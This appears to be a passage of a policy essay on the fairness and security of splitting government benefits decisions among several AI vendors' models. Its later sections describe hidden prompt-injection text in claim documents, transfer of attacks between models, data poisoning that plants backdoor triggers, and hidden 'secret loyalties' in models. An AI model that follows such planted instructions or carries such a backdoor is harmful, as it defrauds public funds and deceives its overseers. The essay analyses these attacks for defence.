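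An average can hide bias in particular places. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, well above the 80% threshold below which US regulators begin to suspect discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data fell below 80% for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. A government that reported one average for all its agencies could miss the same pattern.

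Choosing among equally accurate models may not help either. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that structural biases can cause all the equally accurate models for a task to rate some qualified people as risky. If records show few successful tenants from a district because landlords used to turn away people from there, any model that predicts those records well will probably give applicants from that district lower scores.

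Political bias could spread in the same way, through shared training text and similar fine-tuning. An official who asks three vendors' models to summarize the arguments for a reform may mistake their agreement for neutrality when all three lean the same way. In casework, political information can turn up in unexpected places, such as a party subscription on a bank statement. An office could test whether this affects decisions by copying 1,000 files and changing only the name of the party. The test doesn't require officials to decide which claims are valid, because the party should make no difference to any of them. If one vendor's system refuses 20 more claims with one party's name than with the other's, the office can demand a correction or change vendors, but changing vendors won't help if every vendor's system shifts in the same direction.

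The office could then remove party names, and perhaps claimants' names and nationalities, before any system reads the file, but that may not be enough. Other details, such as an address or type of employer, could reveal much of what the office had deleted. The pymetrics games collected no obvious demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from every model it built, yet the models still disadvantaged Black applicants for many positions.

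## Equal treatment when vendors' systems decide differently

When an office divides files among vendors, it sends each file to only one of them. Which vendor reads the file therefore matters to a claimant whom only one vendor's system would refuse, but not to a claimant whom every system would refuse.

Suppose the office splits its 100,000 claims at random between two vendors whose systems are each wrong on 5% of claims. The share of claimants who would get the opposite answer from the other vendor is

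2(1 − ρ)(p − p²),

where p is the error rate and ρ the error correlation. Their files are the ones that cross-checking would refer to caseworkers, 4,750 with a correlation of 0.5 and 9,500 with independent errors. Half of these claimants got a wrong answer that the other vendor's system would have got right, and for the other half it was the reverse.

The diversity that makes voting work therefore also leads to unequal treatment when cases are divided among vendors' systems. The table shows both effects, using the common draw for the votes. Most correlations that recent studies found between language models fall between 0.25 and 0.65.

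| Error correlation | Wrong decisions if three systems vote | Claimants whose answer depends on the vendor if two share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 725 | 9,500 |
| 0.25 | 1,790 | 7,125 |
| 0.5 | 2,860 | 4,750 |
| 0.65 | 3,500 | 3,325 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 |

Equal overall error rates do not give claimants equal chances either. Suppose that 80,000 of the claims are valid. Vendor A's system refuses 1% of valid claims and pays 21% of invalid ones, while vendor B's refuses 6% and pays 1%. Each would make 5,000 wrong decisions if it handled every claim, but B's system is six times as likely to refuse someone entitled to the money.

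If the office bought only from A, the choice of vendor would matter just as much, because with a correlation of 0.5, the same 4,750 claimants would still have got the opposite answer from B. But two claimants with the same facts would normally get the same answer. Under a random split, the office sends two such files to different vendors half the time, so about one pair in 42 gets different answers.

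### Equally accurate models that disagree

Researchers use the term multiplicity when several models of similar accuracy decide individual cases differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of it. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if an office replaced its model with another of about the same accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different decision from at least one such model.

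Discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. Two systems with 5% error rates can therefore disagree on at most 10,000 of the office's claims. Ambiguity can be much higher, because each additional model may disagree about different people. In an artificial example by Marx and colleagues, any two of four equally accurate models disagree on half of the cases, but the outcome of every case depends on which model is used. If the benefits office added a third vendor with independent errors, the number of claimants whose answer depends on the vendor would rise from 9,500 to 14,250.

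Marx and colleagues then used data on reoffending to look for the models that disagreed most. In records of people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one made a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which such model was chosen. These are worst cases, and vendors don't build their systems to disagree as much as possible. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many good models exist, their predictions may agree far more than a worst-case analysis suggests.

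Better models may or may not reduce the problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which trained 1,500 medical models, found that larger models conflicted less when their size also made them more accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that disagreement can increase with accuracy, because small changes in training can alter a more complex model in more ways. Both can be true because greater accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement, but simple models may have been well below their maximum, which left room for disagreement to rise.

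According to *Systemizing Multiplicity*, research consistently finds that multiplicity also leads to more arbitrariness for groups that are poorly represented in the data. The office's own figures show how this could happen. If both systems are wrong on 9% of claims with foreign-language papers and 4% of other claims, and their errors are independent within each group, they disagree on about 16% of claims with foreign-language papers and 8% of the others.

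A single language model can be inconsistent too. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies how one model's decisions vary with randomness in its output, the order of the options and rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged. It treats this variation as a matter of fairness and measures it on the same scale as differences between groups. An office with only one vendor could therefore give different answers to two claimants who describe the same facts in different words. To find out how much inequality comes from using two vendors, an office that has both could run 1,000 files twice through each system and subtract each system's disagreement with itself from the disagreement between them.

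Black and colleagues think multiplicity weakens the usual justification for a decision, which is that the office used the most accurate system available. If an equally accurate system would have approved a refused claim, accuracy doesn't explain why the claimant had to face the one that refused it. They cite an analysis of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale saw this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. Pauline Kim, also a legal scholar, has pointed out that nobody is entitled to have a decision-maker choose a particular model over an equally accurate one.

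Kim's point is convincing for jobs and loans, where applicants usually have no right to a favourable answer. A claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit has no right to be assessed by vendor B's system, but does have a right to the money. The claimant also cannot apply elsewhere, unlike the job applicants Creel and Hellman had in mind.

### How consistent human officials are

Any fair assessment of a vendor lottery has to compare it with the lottery claimants already face among officials. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges, along with decisions by asylum officers and appeal bodies. Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. In one regional office, some asylum officers accepted no Chinese applicants while others accepted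 up to 68%.

These gaps have not closed. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that individual judges in San Francisco granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of asylum cases over about six years. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) cautions that some of the difference comes from the cases themselves, since judges may see applicants of different nationalities, with and without lawyers, or in detention. Its figures also show why consistency alone is a poor goal. Judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. When judges refuse nearly everyone, they have less room to differ, but their decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

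Disability benefits are closer to the office's work. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, estimated in *Social Security Disability* (2017) that a typical claimant's chance of winning an appeal could vary by up to 46 percentage points depending on the judge, after allowing for differences between claimants and hearing offices. Officials at the Social Security Administration said this much variation was unsurprising because the appeals are complex. At the initial stage, Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013) that 23% of applicants were on the margin, meaning roughly that a lenient examiner would accept them and a strict one would not. The economist Koning calls this an uninsured risk for applicants. Taylor's *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context* responds to the asylum study by placing its disparities in a longer history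 of similar ones at other agencies.

A vendor lottery that changes the answer for 4.75% of claimants looks mild by these standards. The comparison is loose, because the 23% covers the whole range from strict to lenient examiners, while the 4.75% compares two systems with an assumed error rate. Deciding disability claims also takes more judgement than checking payslips.

Inconsistency between human judges is still a weak excuse for inconsistency between vendors' systems, because officials can do much more about the latter. The office can run any file through both systems for very little money and list every claimant whose answer depended on the vendor, whereas having two judges hear the same asylum case independently would be expensive. That makes it hard to defend leaving those answers as they are.

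Caseworkers might correct some of the inequality before signing, but they would probably change little, since they usually sign without reading the file again. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to test this, using a field experiment in selective college admissions. Each reviewer saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, so the researchers could measure whether the choice of model affected the outcome. The benefits office could do the same by comparing final decisions on the claims where its two vendors' systems disagree.

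### What the law requires

Equality law adds little when a claim has one correct answer. If the office wrongly refuses a claimant, they can appeal on the ground that the statute grants the benefit, without mentioning the other vendor. If the refusal was correct, the claimant gains little by pointing to someone whom the other vendor's system paid by mistake. Arguments about equal treatment matter most where the statute leaves room for judgement, as with the claimant and lodger who may be a couple.

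In the United States, claimants could try the equal protection clause. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner in return for connecting her house to the water supply, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court held that one person, a "class of one", can sue if the government intentionally treats them differently from people in the same position without a rational basis. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court refused to apply this to public employees, because decisions based on individual judgement inevitably differ. It gave the example of a police officer who can stop only some of the drivers speeding on a busy road.

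A claimant assigned by chance to the less favorable vendor's system would probably also lose under *Olech*. The office singled nobody out, and keeping two suppliers is probably a rational basis for dividing the work. *Engquist* might be less of an obstacle, since benefits officials usually have less discretion under their statute than traffic officers do.

Federal administrative law offers a better argument, at least against federal agencies. Courts can set aside arbitrary decisions, and in *Independent Petroleum Association of America v. Babbitt* (1996) a federal appeals court held that an agency must treat similar cases alike unless it has a legitimate reason not to. An agency that paid one claimant and refused another on the same facts would struggle to find such a reason in their files. But the refused claimant would first have to find the other claimant, and a court that ruled for the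 refused claimant would often only tell the agency to decide again.

In Britain, the leading case is *Gallaher* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment and that consistency is desirable but not an absolute rule. Several companies had settled in an investigation into tobacco price-fixing. One of them had received what a judge called an "oral assurance unwisely given" that it would benefit if another company's appeal succeeded, as Administrative Law Matters' *"Unfairness" in Administrative Law* recounts. When an appeal did succeed, the regulator repaid the company that had received the assurance, and the Supreme Court allowed it to refuse repayment to others.

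Unequal treatment still needs a valid reason, according to Carter's *Public and regulatory*, and courts review that reason for rationality. Unfairness alone is not enough, according to Goudie's *Administrative Law Principles* (2018). A British office could therefore probably defend splitting cases randomly between two vendors during a short trial. Its defence would be weaker if it had known for years that thousands of answers depended on the vendor. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal found it irrational for the government to leave a known problem in Universal Credit unfixed. When a payday fell early, the automated calculation counted two monthly wages in one month and cut the benefit payment.

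German law is more favourable to claimants in some cases. Under Article 3 of the Basic Law, an authority with discretion must follow its own established practice unless it has a good reason to depart from it. The Federal Administrative Court applied this principle to subsidy guidelines in April 1997. If the office had always treated lodgers as single and one vendor's system began to treat them as partners, a claimant could invoke the earlier practice. If the two systems had differed from the start, there would be no settled practice to invoke, though a court might well find the inconsistency itself arbitrary. The rule binds each authority only within its own area of responsibility, so two cities could use different vendors. It also gives nobody the right to have an unlawful decision repeated.

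Germany's social code also allows a fully automated decision only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. An office that ran both systems and got different results would arguably have such a reason.

European Union law requires equal treatment and gives people a right to good administration. In *Agencja Wydawnicza Technopol v OHIM* (2011), a publisher wanted to register "1000" as a trade mark and pointed to similar marks that the EU's trade mark office had accepted. The Court of Justice held that the office must consider its earlier decisions and ask with special care whether to decide the same way, but that nobody can rely on an unlawful decision made in someone else's favour. A similar duty would require an EU agency with two vendors to notice when their systems treated similar files differently, but not to copy the more generous answer.

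The right to an explanation may be more useful to claimants in the EU. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a person who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and suggested that this might include how different data would have changed the result. The right may still apply when a caseworker signs the decision, because the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An explanation that applied to only half of the claimants would show that the office used two systems.

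None of these cases involved a choice between two AI systems, so any result for such a choice is a prediction. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), which examines multiplicity in hiring under Canadian discrimination law, notes that legal scholars have written little about this kind of arbitrariness.

### Remedies and their cost in diversity

The office has several ways to stop a claim's outcome from depending on which vendor's system decides it. The table assumes an error correlation of 0.5, that 80,000 claims are valid, and that caseworkers resolve disagreements correctly.

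| Arrangement | Claimants whose answer depends on the vendor they drew | Wrong decisions | Use of diversity within the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split between two vendors | 4,750 | 5,000 | Two systems, but neither checks the other |
| One vendor for the whole function | 0 | 5,000 | None |
| Majority of three on every claim | 0 | 2,860 | Full |
| Two systems, disagreements referred | 0 | 2,625 | Full |
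| Random split, all refused claimants appeal to the other vendor's system | 0 | 3,575 | Only for refusals |

Using one vendor per function is the simplest remedy, but it leaves each claim without a second check. Some inequality also remains between functions that apply the same rule. The housing agency's system might treat a claimant and a lodger as a couple while the income-support system treats them as single, and the claimant could lose out under both decisions. Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the objection that people can too easily learn what a single algorithm rewards. Claimants with good advisers would then have an advantage.

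With voting, the office treats everyone alike because the same three systems decide every claim. Its choice of vendors also matters less. Switching from a single vendor to another with independent errors would change 9,500 answers, while replacing one of three voting systems would change only about 900. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports a similar benefit in medicine, where combining models and letting them abstain on some cases reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy.

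Referral goes further by giving the disputed claims to people, but people disagree too. If two caseworkers each decided 10% of the 4,750 referred files wrongly, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 855 files, and the outcome for those claimants would depend on which caseworker handled their claim. That is still less than a fifth of the number affected by the vendor lottery, and managers could reduce it further by having a second caseworker read the hardest files.

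Disclosing which system assessed a claim doesn't reduce the diversity of systems, but it changes no decisions by itself. If each decision letter named the system and its version, a tribunal or a welfare charity could notice that one vendor's system refused more people. Claimants might also time their applications to get the more generous system if the office assigned vendors predictably.

Black and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of openness, in which developers write down in advance what a model must do besides being accurate, and why. In their loan example, the model must be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and have nearly equal rates of correct approval across demographic groups. A benefits office could set a maximum rate of wrongful refusal, which would have excluded vendor B's system in the earlier example. However, each added requirement is likely to make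 the remaining systems more alike.

If every refused claimant appealed to the other vendor's system, the office would pay any claim that either system approved, so it would not matter which system decided first. The office would wrongly refuse 2,100 claimants and wrongly pay 1,475. But many people who are refused never appeal. Under the random split, 1,900 claimants with valid claims are refused only because of the vendor they were assigned. If a quarter of them appealed, 1,425 would still go without the money. The office could avoid this by sending every refusal to the other system automatically.

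A second vendor also makes it harder to advise claimants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* warns that steps that would change one model's decision may not change another's. If the first system refuses a claim for lack of an employer's letter, the claimant might spend weeks getting one, only for the second system to refuse the claim for a different reason.

### Deliberate randomization

A government could also accept that chance plays a part and try to use it fairly. Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody thought about, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires random choice when a good is scarce. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a slightly weaker claim should still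 have some chance of getting the good, and who recommends a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

Suppose a housing agency has two flats for three families, and scores the strength of their claims at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If it picked the two highest scores, the third family would never get a flat. In the lottery that Jain and colleagues describe, each family's chance in the first draw is its score divided by the total, here 45%, 30% and 25%. The agency then removes the winner and draws again between the other two. Over both draws, the families' chances of getting a flat are about 79%, 65% and 56%. If three agencies with the same scores held separate lotteries, the third family would have about an 8% chance of losing all three.

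Using several vendors could improve such a lottery. Jain and colleagues think it is unfair to base a person's odds on one arbitrarily chosen model when equally accurate models would score that person very differently. The housing agency could instead average several vendors' scores, or adjust the odds where the vendors disagree. Either method would keep all the vendors in use and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The lottery might be unpopular, though. *Systemizing Multiplicity* cites a 2024 study that found strong public aversion to randomness in automated decisions.

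Jain and colleagues include welfare benefits among the goods that can be scarce, and a hardship fund with a fixed budget is scarce. But people who qualify for income support have a right to it, and Broome's case for lotteries does not cover rights, which simply determine what must be done. Splitting files randomly between the vendors would still give the office a fair comparison of their systems, but it could get the same information by running both systems on every file.

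## Attacks that work on several models at once

Running every file through two systems works well against accidental mistakes but less well against someone trying to cause a mistake. Three independent systems would all be wrong on only 12 or 13 of the office's 100,000 claims, and an honest claimant will hardly ever file one of those by chance. An attacker can search for such a claim and then file copies of it. Cowan (2003) drew this distinction for computer security in a mailing-list exchange, *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, arguing that different systems help against random, independent faults, but a security engineer has to stop an intelligent adversary.

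### A payslip with hidden instructions

Suppose a claimant who earns too much to qualify uploads a payslip containing an instruction for any AI system to recommend payment, written in text that software can extract but people cannot see. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material a model will process. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that such an attack can work because a model receives the office's instructions and the claimant's papers as one continuous text, with only markers to distinguish them.

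Scientists have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in research papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that such text can raise a review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In one informal test, the hidden text had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism. An office might therefore benefit from telling its second system to look for reasons to doubt a claim.

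The office's accuracy tests would probably miss this weakness, because a random sample of 1,000 past claims may contain no such payslip. Two systems could make different mistakes on ordinary claims and still follow the same hidden instruction.

### How often attacks transfer

A transferable attack is an input designed to mislead one model but which also misleads others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gave an early demonstration. Researchers optimised strings of characters on two versions of Vicuna, a small open model. When they added these strings to requests, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude also produced content that their developers had tried to block.

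Such machine-made strings now seem to transfer poorly between different developers' models. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings on a small Qwen model and kept those that worked. These succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Attacks written in ordinary language can transfer between models much better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models through emails, web pages and other material. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model also gave no sign of it in its final answer, the only part a hurried caseworker would read. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability did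 not predict these rates well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini.

The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models.

| Model on which the attacks first worked | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
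| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on the most robust model therefore also worked on most of the others, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The first row is based on only 44 attacks. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others, which may have inflated the rates.

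*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found much less transfer among newer models. It replayed attacks from a public contest, in which people tried to trick an AI payment agent, on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Where the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, 73 of 2,809 attacks made at least one model pay somebody else. Of these, 33 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five. These counts imply that an attack that worked on one model had about a 9% chance of working on any given other model.

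But most of the successes used the same trick, faking the result of a security check. Contestants tried it in 103 attempts, which together worked on seven models from five developers. An attacker who can reword a message may therefore succeed against more vendors' models than a test of fixed texts suggests. Software can also do the rewording, and *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack one frontier system succeeded against others without further training.

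### Which similarities predict transfer

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses, so a shared developer is one sign that an attack may work on several models. The paper covers an earlier contest with 22 models and 1.8 million attempted attacks, and it warns of correlated failures across AI systems.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models on 10,329 inputs designed to get around safety training, and compared how the models internally represented 10,000 harmless requests. When two models had very similar representations, an attack's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some less similar pairs also shared weaknesses, so different representations do not guarantee that an attack on one model will fail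 on another.

Distillation also increased transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, attacks developed on the imitator became more effective against the original. The 2023 strings fit this pattern, since they worked best on GPT models and Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If a developer distils a rival's model and releases the result openly, attackers may be able to use it to develop attacks on the rival's model. Shared fine-tuning data can have a similar effect. In *ThinkTrap* (2025), inputs designed to make a model produce endless text transferred poorly within a model family but well between models fine-tuned on the same data.

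An office can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, so it would have to test them by attacking them. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full collection of attacks to the British and American government AI institutes, which could in principle run it on the systems of companies bidding for a contract.

### What transfer does to a vote

Suppose an attack succeeds on one of the office's three systems and transfers to each of the other two independently with probability t. It wins a majority vote if it misleads at least one of them, which has a probability of

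1 − (1 − t)².

At t = 0.6, this is 84%. At t = 0.1, close to the rate implied by Uchibeke's counts, it is 19%.

| Chance of transfer to each other system | Attack wins a vote of three | Attack misleads both systems in a cross-check | Attack misleads all three systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 60% | 36% |

With the rates for attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of winning the vote would be between 69% and 96%.

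Transfers are probably not independent, because a strong attack tends to work on many models. In an extreme case, 60% of attacks mislead both other systems and the rest mislead neither. The attacker then wins the vote 60% of the time, compared with 84% if transfers were independent. But every win is unanimous, so the office sees no disagreement that would alert it to the attack.

Attackers can also try again. At t = 0.1, an attacker with ten unrelated attacks that each work on one system has an 88% chance of winning at least one vote. In a cross-check, about nine of the ten would produce a disagreement and reach a caseworker.

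The voting rule determines how many systems the attacker has to mislead. If the office pays a claim whenever any system approves it, the attacker needs to mislead only the weakest one. Under a majority vote, an office that used Claude Opus 4.5 alongside two more vulnerable models could pay a claim that Claude had correctly rejected.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant text on web pages that developers later use to train their models. This data poisoning can create a backdoor, so that a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. In a benefits claim, the trigger might be an odd reference number in a doctor's letter.

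Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents this takes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger to each model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

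Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text. At 0.1%, a rate used in one earlier study, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

This could defeat a multi-vendor arrangement, because most developers draw on the same web pages. If three vendors' models learned the same backdoor, all three would recommend payment when they met the trigger, so the office would see no disagreement. Nobody has shown this happening. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into their own training data, whereas developers filter what they collect, and not all in the same way. The models in the study were also much smaller than frontier models, and the backdoor made them produce gibberish, which is simpler than approving invalid claims. In a related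 experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Ghanem suggests detecting this common exposure by planting harmless test phrases in public sources and checking which models learn them. If two bidders' models learn the same phrases, the same poisoned page could probably reach both. The government should also control who can edit its own database of rules and guidance, since an instruction planted there would reach every vendor's system without any training.

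### What makes several systems harder to attack

A second system can make an attack harder, especially when disagreements go to a caseworker. Cowan nevertheless considered diversity poor value for protecting a single resource. Two different systems cost more than twice as much to run as one, but beating both takes somewhat less than twice the effort because they share some flaws. The expense is less of a concern for the benefits office, which can get a second model's opinion cheaply, but each vendor still needs its own security review.

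Failed attacks can also alert the office. If the hidden text misleads only one system, the systems will disagree, and a caseworker will see from the visible payslip that the claimant earns too much. But the office could easily miss the pattern if there were only 20 such files among 4,750 ordinary disagreements. It could look for them by comparing the text that software extracts from each file with the text visible on the page.

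Keeping the choice of systems secret would make it harder for an attacker to rehearse, but governments often publish their contracts, and security engineers normally assume that attackers know how a system works. Some attacks don't require knowing which model is in use. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios.

Random assignment might be more useful than secrecy. Suppose the office has four systems and sends each claim to two of them at random, and that an attack works on two of the four. The attack would mislead both assigned systems one time in six, and the two would disagree four times in six. If a fraud ring filed 30 copies, about five would get past both systems and about 20 would cause disagreements.

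### More vendors, more points of entry

Each vendor also adds staff, software and network connections that an attacker can target. If each of three vendors has an independent 2% chance of a data breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 5.9%. A breach at any one vendor could expose all 100,000 claimants if the vendors vote on every case, because each receives every file, but only about a third of them if the cases are divided among the vendors.

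Dividing claims between systems has the opposite effect on fraud, because the risk depends most on the weakest system. Suppose a fraud ring submits 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, which succeed at the rates seen in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. If Claude Opus 4.5 handled every claim, about five would succeed. If the office split the claims evenly between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 45 would. If the office instead split claims by type, and the ring learned that Gemini handled housing and sent every document there, about 85 would. The contest's rates are not forecasts for real claims, but the three arrangements would rank in the same order whenever one system is weaker than the other.

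### The debate over software monoculture

Computer security experts made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that redundancy protects against random faults but does little against an attack that can reach many identical machines. The Slammer worm had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. The report proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Geer lost his job as a technology chief after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

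Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned whether networks really run "essentially the same software". In *Monoculture*, a magazine exchange with Geer, Aucsmith also stressed the cost of diversity. An airline standardises its fleet to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, updates and antivirus software. He also argued that two systems are little better than one, that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that the weakest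 component largely determines a network's security.

The argument that computers differ is weaker for AI. When many agencies use the same hosted model, they share the same weights, although their instructions and filters may differ. But the vendor can correct a weakness for all of them at once, whereas many machines were still unpatched six months after Microsoft fixed the flaw that Slammer exploited.

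Changing vendors may also give less protection than changing operating systems did. A program written to attack Windows will usually not run on a different operating system, but every vendor's model can read an instruction in plain English. A 50% limit on any one vendor would still prevent a single failure from halting all of the office's work, but it would not prevent a fraud ring from sending its claims to the half handled by the weaker model.

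In 2006 Microsoft announced a cheaper kind of diversity for Windows Vista, which would scramble parts of the code to make attacks harder to spread. eWeek reported that Geer felt "total vindication". An AI vendor could similarly run several variants of one model, but attacks have been found to transfer within model families, which suggests that this would help less than it did for software.

### Checks that do not read the claimant's document

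Ordinary code can stop some attacks regardless of how they affect the models. In Uchibeke's tests, a program compared each payment with the rules before letting it through. Where only approved recipients were allowed, the models alone made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the program in place, they made none in 69,297 runs, while permitted payments went through in 25,370. Uchibeke's company developed the method, but it works for a simple reason. The program checks the actual recipient against a list and ignores anything the attacker has written.

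Such a program cannot tell whether a permitted payment is justified. A claimant who earns too much to qualify may still have a valid account and ask for an amount within the limit. To catch that claimant, the office needs evidence from another source, such as the employer's tax return, which hidden text in a payslip cannot change.

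## Whether several vendors keep one developer from controlling the state

A developer can change its own model, whereas an outsider such as a fraud ring has to trick it. The developer also sets the price, writes the terms of use and decides how long to keep selling the model. Each of these powers can give the developer leverage over a government that depends on it, and adding a second vendor reduces that leverage much more for some powers than for others.

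### Four routes to capture

The most ordinary way for a developer to gain control over the state is to be expensive to replace. Suppose it would cost the benefits office $3 million to move to another system. Over a three-year contract, its vendor could charge up to $1 million a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the office money. If the office kept a standby system and switching cost only $300,000, that limit would fall to $100,000 a year. A standby that costs less than $900,000 a year to maintain could therefore save money, but only if the vendor would otherwise have charged as much as it could.

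Dividing the work among vendors doesn't help in the same way, because each vendor may be just as hard to replace in its own area. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president who works with governments, expects different models to suit writing code, analysing data, managing supplies and choosing military targets, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. An agency that bought this way could end up locked in to four vendors instead of one. Waldron said Pentagon officials are asking cloud companies to make their systems work together, which would make each vendor easier to replace.

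A developer can also threaten to withdraw or change its service. An office that sends its claims to the vendor's computers could lose the service, or get a different model, overnight. A government that runs its own copy of the model is less exposed to this threat. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. It could change the model only by supplying a completely new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. A developer can still refuse to supply newer versions to a government that runs its own copy. Having another vendor weakens either threat, unless that vendor insists on the same conditions.

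Influence through advice is harder to notice. Suppose an official asks a model to compare bids for the office's next AI contract, and the model's developer is one of the bidders. A rival's model might well expose a slant towards one company. The official could also swap the bidders' names in 200 such comparisons and count how often the recommendation follows the name rather than the bid. But rival developers might all gain from larger AI budgets or lighter regulation, so their models could lean the same way without any agreement between the companies, and comparing the models would not reveal the slant. Having several models to choose from can even make advice worse if officials settle on the one that most often agrees with them.

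The last route is an objective hidden in the model, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call a secret loyalty in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. A model with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually works for someone else, most likely an executive at the developer. It might handle 100,000 claims perfectly and help that person only in a crisis, so the office's test results would look normal. It could also give slightly worse advice to everyone except that person. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them, though Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

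### The argument for rival projects

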